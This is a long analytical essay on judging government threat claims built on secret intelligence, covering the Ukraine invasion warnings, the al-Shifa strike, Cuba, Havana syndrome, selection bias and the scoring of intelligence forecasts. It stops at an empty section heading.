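| 14 January | Russian operatives are in place to stage an attack on their own side in eastern Ukraine | Russia blamed Ukraine for a car bombing and other incidents, but no public evidence ties them to this group |
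| 22 January | Moscow is considering Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian MP, to lead a puppet government | Never confirmed |
| 3 February | Russia plans a fake video of a Ukrainian atrocity, with actors as mourners | Never confirmed |
| 11 February | An invasion could come "any day now" | It came 13 days later |

Officials cleared each item with the intelligence agencies, which refused to reveal how they had learned it. The claim about Murayev shows how little evidence the public could be left with. In FCDO's *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022), the British foreign ministry wrote "We have information" and named him and four other politicians, but DW reported that it declined to provide evidence. Hardly anything could have refuted the claim, because the ministry had said only that Moscow was considering him. Euromaidan Press' *UK warns of Russian plan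 for coup in Ukraine* pointed out that Murayev was under Russian sanctions, which made him an odd choice but didn't rule out that Moscow was considering him.

### What anyone could see

Outsiders could check the American claims about Russian troops. The American map used commercial satellite photographs and gave coordinates, so a journalist could order a new picture of the same field. Residents also posted videos of passing armour on social media. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, written days after the invasion, called the resulting public picture "exceptionally coherent". Washington could not control which pictures of Russian tanks the public saw, whereas the Soviet physicians who lectured on Sverdlovsk had chosen every autopsy photograph they showed their audience.

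Photographs could show that an army was ready, but not whether Putin would order it to attack, because a government that only wants to frighten its neighbour also needs a large and visible army. Suppose an outsider in December thought there was a 30% chance of an invasion. Suppose also that the build-up was certain to continue if Putin meant to invade, and had perhaps a 60% chance of continuing if he was bluffing. Seeing it continue should then have raised the outsider's estimate only to about 42%.

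Preparations that a bluff would not require were stronger evidence of an invasion. In late January, American officials disclosed that Russia was building field hospitals and moving blood supplies towards the border. If these preparations were four times as likely before a real invasion as during a bluff, they would raise the probability of an invasion from 42% to about 74%. But satellite images could not show stored blood, so the public again had to trust officials on this point.

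The December map also stated that Russian plans involved moving units to and from the border "to obfuscate intentions and to create uncertainty". A withdrawal would therefore have fitted the warning as well as an advance did, much as a lack of evidence had fitted Team B's claim about a submarine detector. But the warning could still be tested, because it forecast an invasion in early 2022. If Russia had still not attacked by summer, a feint could not have explained the delay.

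### What the secret sources knew

Jones says the evidence shown to Biden in October combined intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. American agencies had penetrated the upper levels of Russia's political, intelligence and military leadership. In an interview in *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami* (Freedman and Freedman, 2026), Tony Radakin, then head of the British armed forces, recalled "extraordinary intelligence" that made London very confident. Outsiders still don't know who the human sources were or what they had seen. Most of these recollections also come from officials whose reputations the invasion improved.

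On 12 January 2022 William Burns, the director of the CIA, told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russia planned to seize Hostomel, an airport north-west of Kyiv, and fly troops in. Russian airborne forces attacked the airport at the start of the invasion, which supports the warnings. An analyst might have guessed from a map that Russia would attack an airport near the capital, but the whole plan would have been much harder to guess.

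The secret part of the warnings had less independent corroboration than it seemed to. In November Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, forecast an attack in January or February and said his assessment was almost the same as the Americans'. But he also said the Americans had been sharing their assessment with him, and the CIA had helped to build 12 secret bases in Ukraine that intercepted Russian communications. Britain agreed with the assessment, but it was also working closely with the United States.

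Some evidence suggested that Russia would not invade. In February, American analysts were puzzled to find that Russian field commanders did not know the war plan and that arriving troops did not seem to expect a fight. An analyst who heard only those units might reasonably have predicted an exercise. The agencies judged that Putin was sharing the decision with very few people until the last moment. That could have been another excuse for missing evidence, like the temporary wall at Djerf al-Naddaf, but this time the agencies had sources close to the people making the plan.

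### Why allies accepted the troops and doubted the war

France and Germany did not dispute that a large Russian force was near Ukraine. When Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors in November, French and German officials asked why Putin would invade and argued that the force would struggle to occupy the country. They wanted more proof, and the Americans supplied some but withheld much of the raw intelligence. Mistaken intelligence on Iraq had also damaged American credibility. That was a good reason to discount secret claims about Putin's intentions, but not the presence of an army that anyone could photograph.

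The French chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, later said that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, accept that the French were right about how hard conquest would be. They blame the mistaken conclusion on mirror-imaging, since French analysts assumed that Putin would see the difficulty as they did. The Americans, however, had intelligence that Moscow believed it could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Anyone who believed that would expect an invasion to bring few losses. The disagreement was therefore about what Putin expected, which satellite images could not show. Allied intelligence persuaded French military intelligence only on the evening before the attack.

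German doubts were at first closer to the American view than they might seem. Bruno Kahl, the head of the BND, said in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not yet decided to, as the White House had said in December. But just before the invasion, Kahl reportedly told Burns that Russia would not invade, and Kahl was in Ukraine when the invasion began.

Zelensky had more to lose from a false alarm than any other leader. In January 2022 he told Biden to "calm down the messaging", because talk of war was causing panic in the markets. Estimates put the economic cost at more than $15 billion. He also feared that people would flee and that Putin would call it a provocation if he mobilised the army. And he wondered why Washington had not sent better weapons sooner if the danger was so urgent. It is sensible to check whether a claimant acts on its own warning, but Biden could believe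 the warning and still hold back, because he was anxious to avoid a direct war with Russia.

These public denials were hard for outsiders to interpret, because a president who expected an invasion might have said much the same to keep people calm. Zelensky's doubt seems to have been real. According to the Ukrainian news site NV, he said on a podcast in October 2026 that he had not believed a full-scale invasion would come. His commanders expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. Gustafson and colleagues write that, as a result, Russian forces in the north at first outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

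NATO members never agreed about Putin's intentions. After a month of briefings, the doubters agreed to start planning for an invasion without conceding that there would be one. That was a good compromise, since little is lost if a sanctions plan goes unused.

### The fall of Kyiv that did not come

Milley and his colleagues expected Kyiv to fall within days. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. Russia never took Kyiv, and the general who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight.

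Sources inside the Russian leadership could report what Moscow planned and how long it thought the war would last, but they had no special knowledge of how well Ukrainians would resist. The 72-hour figure was therefore a poor forecast, though good evidence of what the Russians believed. American analysts nevertheless made much the same forecast. Gustafson and colleagues suspect that these analysts were overcorrecting for Afghanistan, whose government had collapsed unexpectedly fast in August 2021. Analysts of Iraq had similarly overcorrected for what they missed before 1991.

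Ukrainian secrecy made the forecast harder. The British government sent a junior defence minister to Kyiv with orders not to return without Ukraine's defence plans. Radakin recalls that the minister came back with something more like "crayon drawings", and that the British learned only later that the Ukrainians had been hiding the real plans even from their friends. Overrating Russia made helping Ukraine look futile, and some critics think that allies would otherwise have sent more weapons earlier.

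### What a deadline does to a claimant

Biden's officials knew that everyone would see within months whether they were right, and that another failure after Iraq would be humiliating. Officials in that position have a strong reason not to raise a false alarm, which makes their warning better evidence. The officials who accused Moscow of using yellow rain, by contrast, could keep repeating the charge for years.

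The warning also did not help the American and British governments justify a war they had already chosen. Biden wanted to avoid fighting Russia. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, asked for a paper on whether to support Ukraine or look the other way about five days before the invasion, according to Radakin. Both governments wanted a united NATO, and an alarming forecast helped with that, but they could have pursued unity without predicting an invasion by spring.

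A deadline makes people careful about a claim only if the claim is definite enough to be proved wrong. American and British forecasts named 20 January and 16 February as likely dates, and both passed without an invasion. American officials later preferred phrases like "any day now". That was reasonable, because an army in position can attack at a few hours' notice, but a looser forecast is also harder to get wrong. The deadline gave officials no reason to be careful about smaller claims, such as the British claim that Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev to lead a pro-Russian government in Kyiv, or the American claim that Russia planned to fake a video as a pretext for invading. Few people were going to check those once Russia had invaded.

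Success may also have made officials less careful. Gustafson and colleagues note that governments later released assessments held with only medium or low confidence. One official explained that "it doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it" because getting ahead of Putin mattered more. People who learned to trust these releases in February 2022 could easily miss that some later ones were less certain.

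### Warnings that may defeat themselves

U.S. officials published their intelligence partly because they hoped that exposure would deter Putin, or at least discredit his pretexts for invading. When a warning prevents the event it predicts, the people who gave it look wrong.

When a publicly predicted act doesn't happen, how strongly that counts against the prediction depends on how easily the other side can change its plans. Suppose an outsider gives a 50% chance that an invasion plan exists, and that publicity would make Moscow abandon a real plan 30% of the time. If the deadline passes without an invasion, the outsider's belief in the plan should fall to about 23%. A fake video is much easier to cancel. If exposure would stop a real one 80% of the time, its failure to appear should lower a 50% belief only to about 44%. The missing video is therefore only weak evidence against the American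 claim, but for the same reason it would not have exposed an official who had invented the plot.

*Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Riemer 2022) concludes that the disclosures helped unite opposition to Russia but did not deter the Kremlin. Blinken believed that they had at least delayed the invasion, and Jones agrees. If so, the forecast of an invasion on 16 February might have matched Russia's plans until publicity changed them. The forecast might also have been mistaken from the start. No public evidence shows which, so the possibility of a delay shouldn't count in the forecasters' favour.

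Some Ukrainian leaders feared that the predictions might help to start a war. By 2026 Zelensky was complaining that Ukraine's partners had not done enough before the invasion to bring Putin to the negotiating table. If they had done more and talks had prevented the invasion, the warning would not have been vindicated, and many people would probably remember it as an inflated claim like those about Iraq's weapons.

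## Claims never settled, and the bias they leave in the record

Russia's invasion settled the argument about Ukraine, but no comparable event has settled whether a medicine factory in Sudan was helping to make nerve gas. On 20 August 1998, 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa plant in Khartoum, killing one person. President Bill Clinton announced that the factory was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and "was involved in the production of materials for chemical weapons". The factory's owner, Salah Idris, denied both charges and went to court, as Karon (2000) reported in *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*.

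### A soil sample from Khartoum

The physical evidence was one soil sample, which a CIA operative had secretly collected outside the factory. Officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical that appears late in the process of making the nerve agent VX. They revealed little else. According to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), an article in the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News, the CIA had supposedly obtained the soil two months before the strike, and a laboratory had analysed it a month later.

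EMPTA does not last long in soil. One of the European laboratories that Idris commissioned to run tests added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2% of it after five days. If the chemical kept breaking down at that rate, less than one part in 15 billion would remain after a month. Cold storage could have slowed the loss, but officials did not say how the CIA had stored the sample.

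EMPTA breaks down into EMPA, a chemical that probably persists for years. Soil that had held EMPTA for more than a day or so should therefore have held plenty of EMPA too. Outside chemists could have learned a good deal from the American laboratory's EMPA figure, but officials did not release it.

The European laboratories tested samples from the ruins and found neither EMPTA nor EMPA. Chemists at Porton Down had detected a breakdown product of sarin, very similar to EMPA, in a Kurdish village four years after a chemical attack, so traces of EMPA should have survived if the factory had spilled much EMPTA. The results are fairly good evidence that the factory did not produce EMPTA. But Idris was paying for the study and needed a clean result, and the limited set of samples could have missed a small spill.

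American officials at first claimed that EMPTA had no commercial use. Within a week the OPCW, the treaty organisation that later checked the Salisbury poison, contradicted them, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998). A laboratory might also have mistaken the residue of a similar pesticide for EMPTA. Someone might have made the chemical elsewhere and carried it past the factory, or the operative might have collected the soil somewhere else. Testing a second sample at a second laboratory would have ruled out several of these explanations. If the reported dates are right, the CIA had about a month to collect one between the first result and the strike.

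Michael Barletta, an analyst at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, weighed the competing explanations in a study that Sudan circulated at the UN with its *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998). He thought that someone might once have made or stored a little of the chemical at or near the site, but that the factory had probably played no part in a weapons programme.

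### The owner and the Iraqi connection

US officials' reasons for the strike changed over time. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* lists a link to bin Laden, the soil sample, and production of chemical weapons for Iraq. Several reasons can make a stronger case than one, but only if officials had them all before they chose the target.

The ownership evidence was weak. Idris had bought the factory about five months before the strike, and American officials later admitted that they hadn't known he owned it. The US Treasury then froze about $24 million of his money. He sued, and in May 1999 the Treasury released the money without defending the freeze in court. That looks like an admission that the case was weak, though a government may also drop a good case to avoid showing its evidence to a judge. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a strongly partisan outlet, Kroll Associates investigators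 working for Idris found no sign of secret activity at the plant and no more security than at any other chemical factory. They did find that Idris had commercial links to the Sudanese state.

Trade with Iraq was real but ambiguous. On 25 August officials told the Associated Press that the plant had worked with Iraq and that the chemical in the soil was unique to Iraq's recipe for nerve gas, according to Green Left's *Big holes in Washington's excuse for terrorism*. A Reuters headline from the same day, listed by the Acronym Institute (1998), concerned a pharmaceutical that was Sudan's only export under the oil-for-food programme, the UN scheme that let Iraq sell oil to buy necessities. Sudanese drug makers therefore had a lawful reason to deal with Baghdad, and their contacts would have looked much the same to a spy whether they were discussing medicine or VX.

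### Why nobody could check afterwards

Sudan asked for a UN investigation, but the United States opposed it. The World Socialist Web Site reported that National Security Council officials repeatedly refused to let independent analysts verify the evidence and refused to look at what Idris had gathered. The Clinton Library has since declassified a memorandum to the President about the bombing, but no outside laboratory is known to have tested the CIA's soil sample.

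The missiles also destroyed most of the other ways to check the claim. On 19 August an inspector could have opened the vats, read the production records and swabbed the drains. By 21 August a negative swab could mean that fire had consumed the chemical or that the owner had cleaned the site, and a positive one could mean that somebody had planted it. The attack removed the evidence most likely to show that the government was wrong, though a government confident in its sample and afraid of another bombing might reasonably have attacked anyway.

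The embassy bombings had killed more than 200 people, and any president would have been under pressure to retaliate quickly. That pressure is enough to explain why officials might have accepted a thin case. Clinton's critics suspected instead that he wanted a distraction, because he had admitted an affair with a White House intern three days before the strike.

Some later evidence helped the administration's case. In 2001 Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda, testified about chemical-weapons work in Khartoum. An article in The New York Review of Books called his testimony "partial, but nonetheless striking" corroboration. But the place he described was not al-Shifa, so his testimony is much stronger evidence that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons in Sudan than it is for the choice of target. Germany's ambassador, Werner Daum, had told Berlin on the day of the strike that the factory mainly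 made medicines such as antibiotics and malaria drugs. His report does not rule out weapons work, since a drug factory could also do such work in secret.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the charge against the factory, though Clinton and his senior advisers still believed it. The charge was probably wrong, but it remains unresolved.

The United States has more recently accused a different Sudanese government of using chemical weapons. In January 2025 it imposed sanctions on the army's commander without publishing evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Sudan denied the charge and complained that the United States had not taken it to the OPCW. In September 2026 newspapers described documents, videos and text messages that appear to show the army making and stockpiling chlorine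 weapons, according to Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026). Security officials from an unnamed Middle Eastern country had supplied the material. The material may prove genuine, but outsiders don't know which country chose it or which side that country favours in Sudan's civil war.

### Cuba's biotechnology

On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said in a speech that the United States believed Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Cuba had an advanced biotechnology industry that made vaccines for export, and much of its equipment and skill could also serve a weapons programme. Bolton offered no public evidence that Cuba had used them that way.

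That February, Bolton's office had asked for clearance to use stronger wording. Christian Westermann, a biological weapons analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, forwarded the draft to the CIA with a note disputing it. Bolton summoned and berated him, then tried to have him moved to other work. Carl Ford, who had run the bureau, described the episode to senators in 2005, when Bolton was seeking confirmation as ambassador to the UN. Bolton replied that he had objected to the analyst going behind his back, not to the analyst's opinion.

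Westermann kept his job and didn't change his opinion, and the intelligence agencies cleared the milder sentence that Bolton eventually used. Ford himself had used almost the same sentence before the Senate in March 2002. The bullying therefore doesn't explain the published claim, though it may have made other analysts who heard about it more careful about what they wrote down.

Bolton also had a fair reason to distrust earlier, calmer assessments. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading Cuba analyst, had helped to draft a 1998 report that played down the Cuban threat, and in 2001 the FBI arrested her for spying for Havana. Her spying was a reason to discount the report's reassurances, but it was not evidence that Cuba had a weapon.

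In 2004 the agencies reassessed Cuba under stricter standards adopted after the failure in Iraq. They now judged it unclear whether Cuba had an active weapons effort. Nobody had shown that it didn't have one, and nobody was likely to without treaty inspectors.

### The unexplained illnesses

The agencies have also disagreed about whether an attack happened at all. Starting in 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers, first in Havana and then elsewhere, reported sudden pressure or noise in the head, dizziness and lasting pain. More than 1,400 federal officials have reported such symptoms, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*. Many believe a foreign power used a secret weapon on them.

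In March 2023 the intelligence agencies published a joint assessment that a foreign adversary was "very unlikely" to be responsible for Havana syndrome. They suggested earlier medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental causes instead. They repeated the conclusion in January 2025, but two of the seven agencies had changed their judgments. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of people. The other saw a roughly even chance that such a weapon existed, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported cases. "Roughly even" may reflect hardly any evidence, as with the even chance the agencies gave that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons program.

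On 11 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Her office justified the withdrawal by saying that they left out evidence, mischaracterised sources to suppress other explanations, and relied on an unethical medical study (Nava 2026, *Outgoing DNI Tulsi Gabbard rescinds ‘ethically flawed’ Biden-era Havana Syndrome findings*). If the first two charges are true, they are serious. The ethical complaint bears less on whether the finding is true, because researchers can treat participants badly and still measure them correctly, unless the mistreatment changed who took part.

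Gabbard's decision left the agencies with no joint judgment in force, but it did not establish that someone had attacked the officials. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government task force was investigating in July. On 8 December, Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee released a report accusing the agencies of playing down cases for years. Former officers who had fallen ill said the report proved the government had abandoned them, according to Raw Story's *Havana syndrome victims say new report proves the CIA betrayed them* (2026). Even if the agencies did neglect sick employees, that would not show what had made them sick.

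The claim is hard to settle partly because it has narrowed. If doctors explain 1,300 of 1,400 cases, someone can still hold that a weapon caused a few of the remaining hundred. Probably only a captured device, or a source who had used one, would settle the question, and such evidence could only confirm the claim.

### Which claims reach a verdict

A count of right and wrong warnings has to omit the unsettled claims about Al-Shifa, Cuba and the illnesses, as well as the possibility that somebody used an unidentified chemical in Laos. These omissions would not distort the count if true and false claims were omitted equally often, but several things make one kind or the other more likely to be included. This selection bias arises because some claims are more likely than others to be checked, published or remembered.

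Physical evidence can confirm a true claim more easily than it can refute a false one. In October 1962 a few aerial photographs proved that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. No photograph could have proved that Iraq had no germ trucks in 2003, because the trucks could have been somewhere outside the picture. Disproving the claim took an invasion, access to the factories and their staff, and more than a year of searching. If the United States had never invaded Iraq, Curveball's story might still be unsettled, like Bolton's claim about Cuba.

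Secrecy, by contrast, keeps correct claims out of the record, since agencies often don't disclose that they were right. Britain and the United States said almost nothing in public about Pasechnik's revelations for years, and the German government apparently kept its sample of Novichok secret for two decades. A successful warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right, as when publicity persuades the other side to cancel its plan.

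Failures are harder to hide, because they tend to produce inquiries. Alex Bollfrass, who studied Cold War estimates of nuclear programmes, wrote in Good Authority, a political science website for the public, that legislative inquiries and news investigations "expose assessment failures rather than the baseline of competence". Details such as Curveball's hangover are known largely because of the two big American reports on Iraq, and no commission has spent a year explaining why an agency was right.

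Selective memory biases the record further, as Abbot Smith, a CIA official who helped to write National Intelligence Estimates for nearly 20 years, complained in the agency's in-house journal. According to his article, *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an estimate of March 1957 said the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by the end of the year. Sputnik went up in October, yet in 1969 a senator still listed it among the agencies' failures. Readers also simplify what they remember. In September 1962 the agencies considered at length whether Moscow might put missiles in Cuba, and their estimate conveyed that it probably wouldn't. Robert Kennedy later recalled the agencies ruling it out "without reservation".

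### A worked example of selection bias

This distortion is easy to underestimate. Suppose governments make 100 threat claims based on secret evidence, and 40 of them are true. Nobody can see that figure, and outsiders see only the claims that somebody eventually settles.

| | True claims settled | False claims settled | Total settled | Share true in the visible record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims settle more easily: half of the true, a fifth of the false | 20 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 32 | 62.5% |
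| False claims settle more easily: a fifth of the true, half of the false | 8 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 38 | 21% |

The claimants are equally reliable in both rows. Yet an outsider who knew only the first record would think governments are usually right, while one who knew only the second would think they nearly always exaggerate.

The arithmetic has the same form as the likelihood ratio:

odds in the visible record = true odds × (chance of settling a true claim ÷ chance of settling a false one)

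In the first row the true odds are 40 to 60 and the settling rates differ by a factor of 2.5, so the odds in the record are 100 to 60, or 62.5%. Anyone who could estimate that factor could work backwards from the record to the true odds, but in practice nobody knows it, and it surely varies. A predicted invasion gets settled whether the prediction is true or false, so the factor is close to 1. For claims about germ weapons in a closed country, it could be far from 1 in either direction.

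An outsider can put limits on the share of true claims without guessing how the unresolved ones would have turned out. The first record contains 20 true claims, 12 false ones and 68 unresolved. The share of true claims would be 20% if all 68 were false and 88% if all 68 were true. With so many claims unresolved, the range is too wide to show much about claimants in general.

Publicity adds another bias. Suppose that people remember three-quarters of the false claims in the first record, because each caused a scandal, but only a quarter of the true ones. They would remember nine false claims and five true ones, so about 36% of the famous cases would be true. This is close to the real 40% only because two large biases nearly cancel out, which nobody could tell from the famous cases alone.

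Of the seven best-known warnings, from Team B to Ukraine, four proved right and three proved inflated. Historians can describe these cases in detail only because a government fell, a panel opened its files, a scientist talked or an army marched, so the resulting 57% is a poor estimate of how often warnings are true. The cases are still useful for studying how true and false warnings come about.

### Scoring all the estimates

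The obvious remedy is to pick a set of judgments before knowing which became famous, then score every one. Smith tried this and gave up. He reckoned that the 1,200 to 1,500 estimates written since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments, and most were too easy to deserve credit. Nobody could ever check many of the others. For example, estimators might write that a foreign leader was in serious trouble. If nothing came of it, they would never learn whether he had been.

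Smith then offered a smaller test of his own. He listed the most important new Soviet weapons and concluded that, for 15 or 20 years, the estimates had predicted every one before it appeared. But this test has a selection bias because he started from weapons that did appear. He could find weapons the estimators had missed, but not false alarms.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes more systematically. An early version of their work, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, and that existing policy was the main cause. Koch counts nine overestimates among the 16 in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 profile of Montgomery.

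Sixteen cases are few, and each programme gets a single verdict even though analysts may have judged it well in one decade and badly in another. The verdicts can also change. Montgomery argued that American warnings about North Korea's uranium enrichment had followed Washington's hardening policy, and Koch called the assessment dubious. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant with what its staff said were 2,000 centrifuges. The warnings of 2002 may still have exaggerated how far the work had got, but a claim that had been counted as inflated while still unresolved turned out to be partly true.

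Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite result. He compared American, British and East and West German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the German services were wrong about half the time. He also found that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, which would make Iraq in 2003 a rare exception.

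The choice of which cases to count could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose an agency assesses 100 countries, of which 90 plainly have no interest in nuclear weapons. If it gets all 90 right and seven of the other ten wrong, it is right 93% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on the countries that caused concern. The choice of cases does not explain why one study found mostly overestimates and the other mostly underestimates. The studies may have defined those errors differently, since an agency can exaggerate how soon a country will have a bomb while missing a laboratory it has already built.

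Nicholas Miller avoided part of the problem by scoring individual judgments about countries' intentions, including countries that never sought nuclear weapons. His *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* covers 199 testable American judgments from 1957 to 1966. About 78% were right, but accuracy changed sharply over the period.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons | 44% right (32 judgments) | 84% right (51 judgments) |
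| Predictions that it would not | 64% right (11 judgments) | 88% right (105 judgments) |

In the 1950s, more than half of the agencies' nuclear alarms were false. They wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy and Sweden, among others. Even in the 14 judgments where they expressed no doubt, they were right only 43% of the time. Miller thinks the analysts learned from their mistakes, and he tested several other explanations for their later improvement. New satellites, for instance, were mostly watching countries other than those on which the estimates improved. He also left out 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to score. If analysts had become more evasive, their record would have improved even if their analysis had not, but the share of vague judgments was slightly lower in the 1960s than before.

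### The Canadian forecasts

The most thorough scoring of intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) obtained internal reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given their forecasts as numerical probabilities, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then determined what had happened.

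In 94% of 1,514 forecasts, the Canadian analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. The Brier score is a stricter test. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an analyst gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9 squared, or 0.81, so the test penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The Canadians averaged 0.074. They would have averaged 0.240 if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the overall rate at which such events occurred.

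The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they rated unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident in the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this is because the analysts had to defend each judgment to sceptical managers and officials, whereas the academic experts in earlier studies, who were overconfident, had answered anonymously.

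These results are impressive, but the forecasts had passed through several filters.

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts with complete data, made by individual analysts | 1,514 |

Mandel and Barnes checked whether the vague and ambiguous forecasts could have undermined their result. Counting them as near coin-tosses raised the Brier score only to between 0.09 and 0.10, which is still very good. They also answered Smith's worry about easy questions in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which examined 3,622 forecasts expressed in words. They could score only 2,013 of these, or 56%. The scored forecasts were again accurate, and the analysts did as well on the key judgments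 at the front of reports as on the rest.

The first filter matters most for threat claims. It removed the quarter of judgments that explained something, such as the probable cause of an event, rather than predicting something. Claims about whether Iraq has germ trucks or who made a diplomat ill concern the present or the past, so waiting may never settle them. The Canadian record is therefore better evidence about warnings like the one over Ukraine than about warnings like the one over Cuba.

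Stastny and Lehner, in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), also tried to recover numbers from vague American reports, by asking analysts to read each forecast and state the probability it implied. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, pointed out that these readings closely tracked the readers' own opinions about what would happen, so the method may have measured the readers' accuracy as much as the reports'. According to Mandel and Irwin, in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021), most intelligence organisations do not score their forecasts and so do not know how accurate they are.

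Even analysts with a good score can be wrong in most of their alarms about rare dangers. Suppose an agency examines 1,000 suspected weapons programmes, of which 20 are real, and judges 94% of both the real and the imaginary ones correctly. It will raise the alarm over 19 real programmes and 59 imaginary ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be true. The public hears only some of a government's alarms, and a politician usually chooses which ones. The Canadian analysts were writing for officials.

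## What separated the vindicated claims from the inflated ones

Even an accurate intelligence service will raise mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare, so outsiders need ways to tell real alarms from false ones. The table compares the seven main cases on the same five questions and adds four more cases to widen the sample. The first is the missile gap, the claim in the late 1950s that Moscow was far outbuilding Washington in long-range missiles. The second is Rabta, a Libyan factory that Washington accused of making poison gas and Libya said made medicines. The third is al-Kibar in Syria, where Israel bombed a building in 2007 that the United States later identified as a nuclear reactor. The fourth is the warning, before the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb.

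| Case | Verdict | Source and access | Independent corroboration | Claimant's stake | Political pressure | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, 1976 | Inflated | Inference | None on intentions | Sponsors wanted higher estimates | Towards alarm | Slow, partial |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Inflated | Refugees, samples | Weak; most laboratories found nothing | Case against arms treaties | Towards alarm | Poor; Laos stayed closed |
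| Curveball, 2002 | Inflated | One false eyewitness | None | Analysts had committed themselves | Towards alarm | Full, after invasion |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Inflated | Inference | None | Air Force wanted missiles | Divided | Satellites, by 1961 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1980 | Vindicated | Hearsay, satellite images | Of an emergency, not its cause | Proof of Soviet cheating | Towards alarm | From 1992 |
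| Pasechnik and Alibek, 1989–92 | Vindicated | Direct, for their own work | Equipment at the institutes | Asylum, standing | Towards silence | Partial, from 1991 |
| Mirzayanov, 1992 | Vindicated | Direct | A second insider | Alleged grudge | Towards silence | After 26 years |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Vindicated | Spies, intercepts, images | Strong on troops, weak on plans | Reputation after Iraq | Towards calm, from allies | Within months |
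| Rabta, 1988 | Vindicated | Images, supplier records | German prosecutors | Quarrel with Libya | Towards alarm | Libya's own declaration, 2004 |
| Al-Kibar, 2008 | Vindicated | Photographs from inside | UN inspectors' samples | Defence of Israel's raid | Towards caution, after Iraq | Within three years |
| Iraq's bomb effort, 1990 | Vindicated | Purchases, inference | Customs seizures | Support for a war | Towards alarm | Inspectors, 1991 |

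The four added verdicts are fairly well supported. By 1961 satellites had found only a handful of Soviet launchers. Libya eventually declared that it had made mustard gas at Rabta. UN inspectors found uranium particles at al-Kibar. In Iraq, they found a bomb programme larger than Western agencies had realised.

### The kind of source

Vindicated and inflated claims relied on the same kinds of sources. Washington drew the wrong conclusion from samples in the yellow rain case, but samples also settled which poison was used in Salisbury. Pasechnik, whose account was vindicated, and Curveball, who made his up, both presented themselves as insiders. Analysts relied on inference both for the false missile gap and for the correct warning about Iraq's bomb.

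Analysts can misread physical evidence even when it is uncontaminated. In 2001 the CIA examined high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) reports that the agency's lead analyst, who had worked in the uranium industry, quickly decided that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Army's specialists had overlooked the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying, so they thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The tubes were in fact for rockets. Measuring them could show that a centrifuge might use them, but not that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

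### Access and corroboration

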